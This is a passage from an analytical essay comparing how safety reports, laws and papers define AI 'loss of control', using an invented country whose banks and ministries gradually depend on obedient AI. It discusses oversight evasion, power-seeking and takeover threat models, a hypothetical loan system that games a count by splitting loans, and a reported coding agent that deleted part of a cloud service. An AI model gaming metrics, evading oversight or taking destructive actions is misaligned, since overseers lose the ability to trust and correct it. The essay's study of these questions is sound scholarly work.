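In the chapter on autonomy that the footnote refers to, Bengio and colleagues treat autonomy as a capacity for self-rule with several parts. People need values that are really their own (authenticity) and the opportunity and freedom to act on their choices (agency). Both depend on competence, the ability to understand a situation, plan and regulate oneself.

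Nearly all the chapter's evidence is about individuals. In one study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more heavily rated their own critical thinking lower. In another, a chatbot that helped people write shifted both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions towards those it suggested. The chapter also covers emotional dependence, AI companions, mental health and the quality of the information people receive.

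Bengio and colleagues mention society-wide effects only when discussing gaps in the evidence. If people's decision-making skills deteriorate, they may become unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, which could make institutions less accountable. Losses of individual autonomy might also accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross some threshold. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities highly speculative and note that nobody has good methods for measuring them.

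In both of these scenarios, individuals begin to judge less well, and the trouble then spreads to institutions. In the country with the banks, the institutions changed first. The loan officers were competent in the early years, but the banks stopped using them because they were slow, and their skills disappeared afterwards.

A bank director might distrust the loan system, understand its weaknesses and want the old committee back, but be unable to restore it because competitors would take the best borrowers. She still has her critical faculties and doesn't depend on a chatbot. The definition of agency covers her, since she lacks the opportunity to act on her choice, but none of the chapter's evidence concerns people in her position.

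The report's glossary fits the case even more closely. It defines *collective autonomy* as a group's effective capacity to form and act on shared goals, with meaningful options for influencing its circumstances. This describes well what the country has lost, but the chapter on autonomy doesn't develop the idea.

The chapter on the labour market covers another part of this loss of influence, the possibility that AI will lower wages and employment and shift income from workers to the owners of capital. It treats these as economic harms and doesn't discuss whether a government that no longer depends on its workers' taxes would still listen to them, the step that matters most to Kulveit and colleagues.

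So the 2026 edition covers over-reliance, lost wages and competitive pressure in separate chapters, but doesn't describe how they might combine. It also has less room for such a description. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and its part on systemic risks has two chapters, down from six in the 2025 edition. One of the dropped chapters covered market concentration.

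### Overlapping experts, a wider definition

*Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control in much the same words as that year's international report, but specifies that the term includes scenarios in which people passively cede control as well as those in which AI systems actively undermine it. The paper followed an April 2025 meeting in Singapore, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries sought to agree on priorities for AI safety research.

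The Singapore glossary defines control as the activity of monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary, while the international reports define it as an ability, which someone can have without using it. Under the Singapore definition, a bank that no longer monitors its loan system has stopped controlling it, whatever its formal rights. If there is also no clear path to regaining control, the country counts as a case of loss of control.

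The rest of the 2025 passage is narrower and would not help anyone assess the banks. Tegmark and colleagues write that assessing the risk depends "heavily" on forecasting whether AI systems will be able to undermine control, through abilities such as evading oversight, persuading people and carrying out cyberattacks. They also want to know how often and why systems use these abilities.

After the second meeting, in May 2026, Casper and Mindermann (2026) kept the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* but changed "heavily" to "partly". Citing Kulveit and colleagues, they added that loss of control could also come about through gradual, systemic changes in which AI systems acquire more economic, cultural and governmental influence. They recommend research into how this might happen and discussion of how to keep meaningful human control over institutions.

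The last phrase is unusual because in most definitions, people lose control of an AI system or model. Here they might lose control of institutions, which is what has happened to the new government that can't get the banks to lend in poor districts. Of the texts compared here, this one most clearly includes the case, though it is slightly uncertain who gains the influence that people lose. If the banks' shareholders gain it and the AI systems merely serve them, it isn't obvious that the AI systems have acquired any.

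However, the new passage is only two sentences long and has had little effect on the rest of the document. A summary for policymakers lists the most urgent research on loss of control, and every item concerns AI systems or the companies that develop them. The list includes tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and measures of how far AI research has been automated. A government could have all of these and still not know whether its ministries could draft a budget without AI. The list omits such questions because the document covers only technical research, not policy research.

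Many of the same people worked on both series, so the two do not represent opposing camps on the inclusive definition. Bengio, who chairs the international reports, sits on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore text. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the first two international reports, and Stephen Casper belonged to the writing group of all three. Within six months, overlapping groups of experts left passive cases out of one analysis and gave them more room in another.

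The documents most likely differ because they have different purposes. A research agenda can list a subject because few people have studied it, but a review of evidence would have little to report on it.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, is the first report from a third body with some of the same members. The panel consists of 40 scientists and other experts, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The report's executive summary doesn't define loss of control, but it warns that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and that nothing guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. This warning applies more to the tax system that hides its actions than to the banks.

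Other parts of the report are relevant to the banks' situation but don't call it loss of control. According to the chapter on governance, nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. Without one, a bank whose loan officer approves everything unread can claim as much human oversight as one whose officer reads each file. According to the chapter on evidence gaps, researchers understand little about how individual dealings with AI affect civic participation and social cohesion, and existing studies are snapshots that can't show how effects build up over time.

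In a United Nations (2026) press release accompanying the launch, Bengio warned that science can't rule out catastrophic harm from AI, "either on its own or due to malicious users". This is the division into accidents and misuse that Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to, and it doesn't obviously cover harm from obedient systems used by well-meaning banks. Ressa's launch statement came closer to a structural argument, saying that the forces that drive AI forward are not those that will deliver its benefits. The panel plans a comprehensive report for 2027.

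### Definitions for developers and lawmakers

Laws and codes of practice need definitions that a company can apply to its own product. These definitions tend to be narrower, because a company can examine its model much more easily than it can examine a country.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking among the possible sources of this risk. The definition itself does not require the model to resist anyone, but it concerns control of a single model. The developer of the tax authority's model can still retrain or withdraw it, so on a strict reading nobody has lost that ability.

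On a looser reading, the tax authority might not be able to "reliably" shut down a model if doing so also stops the revenue. The wording allows this reading, so the case is unclear, but the list of sources and the code's purpose both support the strict one. A developer can test its model for deception, but it can't easily test whether the tax authority's remaining staff could audit a company by hand.

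California's SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" in its duty to report incidents but doesn't define it. The law also classes as catastrophic the danger of a model evading the control of its developer or user, which requires the model to act. A lawyer could argue that "loss" must mean something different from "evading" and covers a model that nobody was watching. Another could reply that both clauses are about disobedient models. The wording therefore leaves it unclear whether a developer would have to report the death of the man who lost his benefits.

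Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The law therefore doesn't cover a whole country's loss of human influence to AI over twenty years, because such a decline has no single incident and no date of discovery from which a reporting deadline could run.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has the wording that most clearly excludes gradual loss of influence without misalignment. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system acts against its instructions, breaks or alters its operating rules, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals that its designers or operators didn't intend, subverts oversight or shutdown, or otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way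 that harms humanity. The banks' systems do none of these things. The item about scope doesn't apply, because the banks and ministries chose to give their systems more to do.

The bill's definition is narrow about the kind of case it covers but very loose about how serious the case must be. Read literally, it could count a chatbot that ignores an instruction about the length of its answers as loss of control, because the chatbot has acted contrary to its instructions. Yet it could exclude a country that has lost the ability to steer its economy. Presumably nobody would enforce the bill over something as trivial as the length of a chatbot's answers.

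*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The definition does not require the system to have resisted oversight. It could therefore include the country in the banks example, where oversight has failed and nobody intended the results. But the report's recommendations are about detecting an emergency, alerting the right people and containing the damage. In that country these steps would come too late, because the staff who could have replaced the systems would have retired before anyone declared an emergency in the ministries.

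Stix and colleagues' *Loss of Control Playbook* is the most explicit about excluding the gradual loss of human influence, which it does in a footnote. It grades events by severity and persistence, from deviation through bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. But it also describes a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could obtain, the means to cause a severe loss of control, and only a trigger such as misalignment or a malfunction is missing. A country that can't collect taxes or lend money without AI is at least close to that state.

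For Stix and colleagues, the banks and ministries would be a reason to fear loss of control but not an example of it. They propose limiting the settings in which organisations deploy AI and the access and permissions they give it. Those limits would also slow the process that emptied the credit committees, so a government could address structural disempowerment by following the *Playbook*, without accepting the inclusive definition.

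### How the definitions compare

The table applies each document's definition to the country after twenty years. "Counts" means that the wording covers the case, whether or not the document discusses it.

| Document | By its wording | In its analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, interim report, 2024 | Unclear, leaning towards counts | Treats delegation as a cause |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Counts, as a passive case | Brief, then active cases only |
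| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Counts, as a passive case | Left out; partly under autonomy |
| Tegmark and colleagues, 2025 | Counts | Active cases only |
| Casper and Mindermann, 2026 | Counts | Two sentences on gradual change |
| United Nations panel, executive summary, 2026 | Unclear; no definition | Agents that break instructions |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Unclear, leaning towards does not count | Behaviour of single models |
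| California's SB 53 | Does not count; a single death is unclear | Single incidents |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Does not count | Misbehaving systems |
| RAND | Unclear | Emergencies |
| Stix and colleagues | Does not count | A source of vulnerability |

Several of the results are unclear because these definitions refer to an ability to constrain, direct or shut down an AI system without specifying how much harm or disruption using that ability may cause. The banks and ministries still have control if nominal control is enough, but not if control has to be effective. Only the 2026 international report includes such harm or disruption in its definition, and the chapter containing that definition excludes the cases where these matter most.

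The same ambiguity affects the newest proposal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published in November 2026 by the Prime Minister's Office, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. Burnham warned mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction, a very different case from loan decisions.

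Read literally, the demand that humans remain in control could cover the banks and ministries, but they could claim to meet it already because every one of their systems has an override. A compact that required only a human signature would change nothing for them. It would cover the structural case if it required institutions to show that they could use their overrides, perhaps by running without AI for a week each year. A government that insisted on such tests under a compact would also have less reason to fear falling behind other G20 members than one that imposed them through national rules.

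## Control over AI systems and control over society's direction

The banks in the invented country could tell the negotiators of a Manchester Compact that humans control every loan system there. A resident of a poor district could reply that nobody she can vote for controls who gets a loan. Both would be right, because "humans are in control" doesn't specify which humans have control or what they control.

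Control involves someone who holds it and something they control. A bank may control its loan system while the public loses control over the supply of credit. Most official definitions of loss of control concern an AI system or model and identify who holds control only in broad terms, such as "humans" or "anyone". Control over a country's direction is not control over a particular system, and it is usually held by different people.

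Even when every organisation controls its own system, nobody may control what the systems do together. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until the price of one book passed $23 million. Once somebody noticed, either seller could easily have fixed the problem alone by typing in a sensible price. A single bank can't fix a country's lending alone. If it lends at a loss in poor districts, its rivals keep the profitable borrowers and most of the country's lending stays the same.

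### What a government needs in order to be in control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and add that a goal can't be something that is certain to happen anyway. Everyone wants the sun to rise, and it does, but nobody controls it. They also distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach the goal, which can include staff, laws and money as well as software. If a truck driver steals the parcels he is carrying, he is in control, but the delivery company that employs him has lost control of its goal of getting them to customers.

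On this account, an entity must meet four requirements. The new government, which has promised more lending in poor districts, has trouble meeting most of them.

To be in control, the government has to be able to set plausible goals and replace them when they fail. Chin and colleagues also recognise partial losses, in which an entity can't set workable goals in one area. If every lending target would wreck the budget, the government has lost the ability to set goals for credit, even though it can still announce targets there and set workable goals for the national parks. Chin and colleagues also describe how an institution that has paid heavily for an AI system may avoid setting new goals because replacing the system would cost too much.

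It also needs a working *control loop*, which means finding out what is happening, deciding what to do, doing it and then checking the result. The ministries still receive lending figures and the minister can still sign orders, but deciding what to do is difficult because the officials who understood the system they were trying to change have retired. Chin and colleagues draw on a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which holds that a good decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it is trying to change.

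The government could still ask its obedient planning software for a plan. Since a control loop can combine people and machines in any proportion, that might be enough, provided someone in the ministry can tell a good plan from a bad one and an affordable plan exists.

The third requirement is *requisite variety*, a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. An entity's possible responses have to match the disturbances it faces, as a boiler has to be powerful enough for a blizzard. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do in practice (its effective variety). If the owner caps the boiler to save fuel, the house stays cold even though the boiler could heat it. In the early years, the banks could send loans back to their committees but rarely did, so they lost effective variety. When the last loan officers retired, the banks lost intrinsic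 variety as well.

Such a loss can be reversed. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and it reduced its workforce. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. Klarna presumably had little trouble finding people who could do the work. The banks would have more trouble, because nobody has trained as a loan officer for years.

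Finally, the goals of an entity's parts have to be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole, at least where those goals affect each other. A delivery company has no reason to care that a driver wants to learn the guitar after work. But the government has reason to care that banks want the safest borrowers, because that works against lending in poor districts. The loan systems do what the banks want, so this conflict is between the banks and the government.

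So a bank whose goal is profit can meet all four requirements while the government fails several of them. This makes the account useful for working out who has lost control of what. It is less useful for deciding whether the country's case belongs in the same category as that of a rogue AI system, because it counts so many things as loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept that people lose some control whenever they miss a train, and that governments do when they lose an election.

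The account also has a weakness that matters especially for gradual losses. Chin and colleagues express control as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which gives "yes" if *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control if it only ever chooses pairs that give "yes". Suppose that after thirty years the government has learned to want only what the ministries' software can reliably deliver. It would then choose only pairs that give "yes", and would count as fully in control.

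Chin and colleagues' partial answer is that lower goals serve higher ones. A government that gives up on lending in poor districts but still wants to reduce poverty may have lost control of the higher goal. This answer doesn't help if the higher goal fades as well.

### Losing control without AI gaining it

In stories about machines taking over, AI systems gain the control that people lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the same assumption even in its account of gradual dependence, which ends with AI in effective control.

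Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone. AI makes fake evidence easy to produce, but courts still need time and money to check it. If a court receives far more than it can check, its judges can no longer decide cases promptly, but no AI system decides them instead. Similarly, in December 2025 an AI coding agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Customers couldn't do what they had planned, but the agent gained no control over their businesses.

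The country fits this pattern. None of its loan systems has a goal for the country as a whole, so none steers it as the new government hoped to. Some of the lost control may have passed to other people, such as the banks' shareholders, and some may have disappeared. A regulator who looked only for AI systems gaining power would miss both kinds of loss.

AI could also gain power without people losing any. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, while patients can do more too. So even if AI systems become very capable, we need a further argument to show that people will lose power.

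Bales identifies three ways in which humans might be disempowered. *Domination* means being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them if they consent and the coach uses that power for their good. *Incapacitation* means losing the capacity to build a good life, including the ability to get food and shelter and to form friendships. *Disenfranchisement* means that humans lose influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, so neither voters nor a dictator would have any.

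Bales applies these ideas to AI systems that actively seize power. Bales acknowledges but sets aside another form of disempowerment, in which AI makes the world too complicated for people to understand and shape. Using the three terms for the banks and ministries therefore extends them beyond their original purpose.

The loan systems don't themselves dominate anyone. Some philosophers hold that one party can dominate another by being able to control them, even if it never does. But each loan system lacks even that power over its bank, because it would stop if the bank told it to. The banks may dominate their borrowers, but that is a relationship between people. Incapacitation doesn't fit well either, because most people in the country live comfortably, though a family that can't borrow to repair its roof comes closer to being incapacitated.

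Bales's term "disenfranchisement" fits best, but only partly. Voters have lost much of their influence over credit and taxes, but the term concerns humanity as a whole, and if a few hundred shareholders could still redirect the banks, some humans would still be shaping the country. Disenfranchisement doesn't require a hostile AI system, since Bales allows that many systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to.

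Bales also doubts that what to call an outcome can be fully separated from how bad it is. In one of the paper's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Bales thinks that the more undesirable this outcome is, the more reasonable it is to call it disempowerment. Ines and Tomas agree that the loss of self-government would be a disaster, so on this approach they have a reason to call it disempowerment. Tomas could accept that word and still refuse to call it loss of control, which to him describes how a system behaves.

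### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners who discussed autonomous weapons in the 2010s wanted to keep lethal force under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because the person might only press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

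*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The system must be disposed to behave differently if those reasons or facts were different, so good behaviour so far is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its own photographs but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Likewise, a budget system that funds flood defences every year might be responding to the minister's concern for safety or merely copying last year's figures. Telling which requires knowing what it would do if the minister's priorities changed.

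Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system has to track. They accept that a weapon can satisfy the condition when it serves a commander's criminal purpose, so control doesn't guarantee good results. Each loan system tracks the reasons of its bank, because it will favour farmers if the directors decide it should. But it doesn't track the reasons of the new government, since lending stayed the same when the election changed the priorities of the people in power.

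*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then no one meets both requirements.

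Something similar could easily happen at a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. At first, the head of credit knows the system's weaknesses and expects to answer for its decisions. Twenty years later, the engineers who supply the software may understand it but consider lending policy the bank's responsibility, while the directors accept blame for decisions they can't explain.

But even if every bank kept one person who met the condition, each of them might understand only one system, and nobody might understand how the systems together affect poor districts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account for particular weapons, cars and robots. Every AI system in a country could satisfy it with respect to its own operator while the public had no effective control over their combined result.

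Responsibility can also be traced to an earlier decision. A drunk driver who can no longer steer properly is still responsible for a crash, because he was sober when he chose to drink and knew that he would drive. Similarly, the directors who stopped training loan officers in year five might be responsible for what happens in year twenty, if they could have foreseen it. The public could then blame the directors, but that would not give anyone control over what happens in year twenty.

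### Three overrides that nobody uses

Suppose three banks, Larch, Maple and Oak, have not used their overrides for five years. All three have *nominal control*, but they have different reasons for not using it.

Larch's override works and costs little to use. A credit committee reads a sample of decisions every month and hasn't found one worth reversing. Larch still has control, because it could reverse a decision if it found reason to. Chin and colleagues insist that being in control is an active state, but Larch meets this standard too, because their account allows a control loop to include a decision to do nothing.

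If the committee stops reading the sample, the override will still work, but nobody will know when to use it. A useful test of an unused override is therefore whether people would use it if something went wrong. At Larch they would, as long as the committee keeps reading the sample.

At Maple, the override also works, but going back to human review would bankrupt the bank within a year. The directors can use the override, but they have no reasonable choice except to leave it alone.

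Most real cases would be less extreme, and the cost of an override determines which faults it protects against. If using it costs 50 million, sensible directors will use it to stop a fault that would cost them 60 million but not one that would cost 40 million. If dependence on the system raises the cost of the override to 500 million, they will tolerate much larger faults. An expensive override therefore offers some protection against disasters, but very little against a long series of small changes for the worse.

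Oak could afford to switch off its system, but nobody there understands lending well enough to assess an application or predict which borrowers would suffer. Chin and colleagues mention the loss of Air France Flight 447, in which ice briefly blocked the airspeed sensors and the crew, faced with unreliable readings, lost control of the aircraft. They could still move the controls, but they didn't understand what the aircraft was doing. Similarly, Oak's staff can stop the system but can't direct its lending.

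Maple and Oak also need different remedies. The state could cover Maple's losses, or make every bank return to human review at the same time so that none fell behind. Oak needs people whose skills take years to learn, so a subsidy can't produce them by next month.

Experiments offer some support for the worry about skills. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. On a fractions test, they solved 57 percent of the problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. The trials tested individuals doing exercises, so they give little idea of how much skill a bank would lose or how long it would take to recover.

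Not everyone who uses AI ends up like the staff at Oak. In a study of management consultants that Chin and colleagues also describe, those who handed over both analysis and judgement gained no new skills, while those who questioned and checked the AI's work learned to use it better. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing control. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but matches make them better at lighting fires. Oak's staff could forget how to process a loan by hand and still keep control if they became good at testing and directing the software. They would be stuck only if they had to work without the software, which is when they would most need the override.

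After twenty years, the banks and ministries have both Maple's problem and Oak's. Having both makes each harder to solve, because an institution has to survive the cost of human review until its new staff have learned the job.

### Did humanity ever have control?

All of this assumes that people once controlled their society's direction. The engineer Edward Lee denies this in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), arguing that people aren't losing control because they never had it.

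Lee begins by asking who "we" are. If "we" means all of humanity, Lee finds it "patently absurd" to think that 7.8 billion people collectively control anything. Lee also rejects the idea that engineers control technology by designing it, and compares them to a source of mutations in evolution. Lee draws on the French philosopher Alain's remark about fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copy existing boats, and badly made ones sink before anyone copies them, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Similarly, Lee suggests, teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. In a later chapter, *Are We In Control?* (2024), Lee adds that there would be little assurance of a good outcome even if every deliberate design decision were ethical.

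That last point supports the idea of structural disempowerment, which can also happen without anyone making a bad decision. But if Lee is right that nobody ever controlled the country's direction, the country may not have lost anything that counts as control.

One reply is that Lee asks too much of collective control. Chin and colleagues point out that a shepherd with a dog controls a flock without directing each sheep. They also give an example in which humanity completed a control loop. Scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect and the ozone layer began to recover. Institutions acted for humanity without everyone having to decide together. This is only one success, and most of the economy is harder to regulate than a group of chemicals, but it shows that collective control isn't absurd.

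A stronger reply is that control comes in degrees, so people can lose some of it without ever having had all of it. Chin and colleagues think that no entity has absolute control and that what matters is whether it can recover from its failures. They use a distinction from the mathematics of stability between disturbances that die down and those that grow.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the rate of correcting mistakes can matter. Suppose a country's policy mistakes would grow by 10 percent a year if nobody corrected them, and that elections, courts and the press remove 20 percent of the accumulated total each year. The total is then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 every year, and after ten years it has fallen to 28 percent of its original size. If these institutions weaken and remove only 5 percent, the yearly factor is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and after ten years the total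 has grown by 55 percent. The total grows whenever the correction rate is below about 9 percent. The people of this country never had full control, but they would still lose something important if the correction rate fell from 20 percent to 5.

Lee partly accepts this, because the essay ends by urging people not to give up. Lee thinks people can still redirect the process with small nudges, through incentives, penalties and education. If they later became unable to do this, they would have lost an ability that Lee thinks they have now. Whether to call that ability control or influence looks like a dispute about words.

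Whether people can correct course also helps show how serious a loss is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI or a temporary interruption of control doesn't qualify. The country may well not be permanently disempowered by this definition, since a determined government could spend fifteen years training officials and loan officers. But a temporary loss of control is still a loss, as when a driver skids on a wet road and regains control a moment later.

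These replies only partly answer Lee's objection. Chin and colleagues describe humanity as an entity with no central authority, no explicit goals and no designed control loop, and they allow observers to infer such an entity's goals from what it does. But if humanity's goals are whatever its behaviour suggests, they change whenever its behaviour changes, and humanity can hardly ever fail to achieve them. A society that drifted into serving automated firms would seem to have adopted serving them as its goal. Chin and colleagues could answer that the relevant goals are the ideals people would actually choose, but nobody knows how to measure those for all of humanity.

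Lee's question about who "we" are also makes it harder to assume that everyone once had a say. People who have always lived under a dictatorship may never have had any influence over bank lending for AI to take away. To show that someone has lost control, one has to name a person or group who could once do something and now can't. If a government elected in year one could have raised lending in poor districts, and the government elected in year twenty can't, then voters have lost some control over credit. If no government ever could, the loan systems may have changed less than it seems.

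## Whether such a scenario is really free of misalignment

The scenario assumes that every AI system in the country with the banks and ministries follows its instructions. Some of them could be misaligned anyway, because a system can follow instructions and still fail the person who gave them, or fail everyone else. If the systems were misaligned, Ines and Tomas would no longer be arguing about whether people can lose control to AI that works as it should.

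### Four standards for one loan system

Suppose a bank's directors tell their system to keep defaults below 2 percent. A system that stopped lending altogether would follow the *literal instruction* but not the *user's intention*, because the directors wanted a working bank. The systems in the example meet both standards. They lend to people who repay, on terms that the directors would approve if they read the files.

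The *user's interests* include things the user never thought to ask for. The directors wanted faster decisions and got them, but after twenty years their bank can neither lend without the system nor afford to stop it. If foreseeing this would have changed their decision, the system carried out their intention but damaged their interests. But the system is hard to blame, because a bank that had kept its committee might have gone out of business in year six. In the game between Alder and Birch, an adviser that cared only about Alder's profits would have recommended delegating.

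The *interests of society* are wider still. The poor districts need credit, and voters have an interest in being able to change how the economy treats them. The loan systems take no account of either, because no bank asked them to. So the systems are aligned in the first two senses and may be misaligned in the last two. ("May", because cheaper and fairer loans could leave most people better off on balance.)

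An official definition of misalignment goes further than the second standard. In the 2026 international report, Bengio and colleagues define it with reference to society more broadly, as well as developers and users. On that reading, the lending systems may already be misaligned by year twenty, when voters have elected a government to raise lending in poor districts and the systems keep lending elsewhere. The case would still fall outside the report's analysis of loss of control, which requires a tendency to undermine control, because a system can serve society badly without resisting anyone.

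The society-wide standard is awkward to apply to a particular system. If a state bank installed the same loan software and set it to serve the poor districts, the software would become aligned with society, although nothing inside it had changed. A developer therefore couldn't find this kind of misalignment by testing the model before release. The standard also counts a fraudster's obedient chatbot as misaligned, though most people would call that misuse. And a society seldom has one intention. If 52 percent of voters want more lending in poor districts and 48 percent don't, the systems will go against some voters' wishes whatever they do.

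Much of the debate about *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on which standard of alignment people have in mind. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated among a few humans. Kulveit replied that this is true only if "aligned" means something extremely demanding, such as carrying out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. Kulveit calls a system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. Kulveit thinks the scenario can happen even when every system meets this definition, which is close to the second standard.

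Davidson found the clarification useful but still disagreed. If AI systems met Kulveit's standard, Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

### Systems that pursue what people can measure

Systems can also depart from their users' intentions by small degrees. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tells a two-part story of how AI could go wrong without one malicious system suddenly overpowering everybody. In the first part, machine learning makes people far better at getting what they can measure, which may not be what they want, and the result is a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Systems that seek influence for themselves emerge from training only in the second part.

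Suppose the new government, which can no longer plan credit policy itself, rewards banks for the number of loans they make in poor districts. In the first year, one bank's system finds 400 shopkeepers whom other lenders had overlooked and lends each 10,000. The count goes up and the districts benefit. When the system runs out of overlooked shopkeepers, the easiest way to raise the count is to split each loan into ten. It now reports 4,000 loans, but the districts still receive 4 million. An official who notices can rewrite the rule, but a more capable system will find the next loophole sooner. Officials also have fewer ways to check how the districts are doing if AI systems compile the statistics on them too.

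People and institutions have always found measurable goals easier to pursue than vague ones. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarises Christiano's claim that this difference is much larger for machine learning, so systems will keep optimising measurable goals long after those goals have stopped reflecting what people want. The essay then questions whether this is likely enough to worry about.

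The story resembles the case of the obedient banks and ministries in some ways. Nobody builds a system with a hostile goal, and each system follows its literal instructions. In the discussion under the post, Christiano expects that such systems would avoid killing people, and that even after things had gone badly wrong, a video of what they were doing would look fine. Seeing the problem would require understanding facts about the situation that are too complicated for humans. Christiano says that humans end up unable to steer the trajectory of society, which could also describe the country after twenty years.

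But *What failure looks like* presents both parts of the story as problems that arise "if we fail to solve intent alignment", the task of building systems that try to do what their users want. The government would object to the split loans as soon as it saw them, so the system that split them fails the second standard, which the systems in the original example meet.

Each such failure may be tiny. Suppose an AI makes a thousand decisions in sequence, and each preserves 99.9 percent of what the user wanted. If the errors all push the same way and nobody corrects them, only about 37 percent is left at the end (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). An auditor who checked any one of those decisions would find almost nothing wrong.

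Christiano's first part is therefore better described as misalignment spread thinly, so it isn't a clean example of loss of control without misalignment. But whether the system counts as misaligned depends on who the user is. Suppose the minister knows about the split loans and keeps the rule anyway, because voters judge her by the count. The system is then doing what she intends, and only the poor districts have a complaint. An auditor would see the same 4,000 loans in both cases, and would have to find out what the minister knew to tell them apart.

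Such half-aligned systems might not last long. Carl Shulman argued in the discussion of Christiano's post that people who had fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI, and would reverse most of the damage from things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly everything. Davidson similarly argues that millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human, could work on alignment for years while the gradual process unfolded. Davidson allows for one exception, in which the AI researchers don't seek power or care about solving the problem, so they neither sabotage the work nor get far with it.

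### Would aligned advisers prevent it?

If Shulman is right, the obedient systems have to carry the argument by themselves, and it then becomes puzzling that nobody in the country asks one of them where all this delegation is heading. Sceptics of gradual disempowerment have built their main argument on that puzzle:

1. People with truthful and capable AI advisers would learn in advance that they were about to lose their influence.
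2. They would want to keep it, if only for selfish reasons.
3. Their advisers would help them keep it, either alone or by agreement with others in the same position.
4. So if people lose their influence for good, either the advisers weren't really aligned or some people chose the outcome.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised this objection in the 2025 forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He doubts that the scenario is plausible if developers can align each system with the person or organisation it serves at little extra cost. One of Kulveit's co-authors called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. Christiano and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy had earlier said much the same in response to Critch's production web story.

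Greenblatt also has a version that doesn't require the agreement in step 3. People own capital, and AI makes expert representation cheap enough for every owner to afford. A representative can copy any strategy that a ruthless competitor uses to gain wealth, then give the owner the proceeds. Forum writers call this the strategy-stealing assumption. Owners would then keep roughly their initial share of influence, as long as they saved as much as everyone else. Kulveit answers that owners would have trouble picking the right assets in such a fast-changing economy, and would depend more than ever on a state willing to enforce their property rights.

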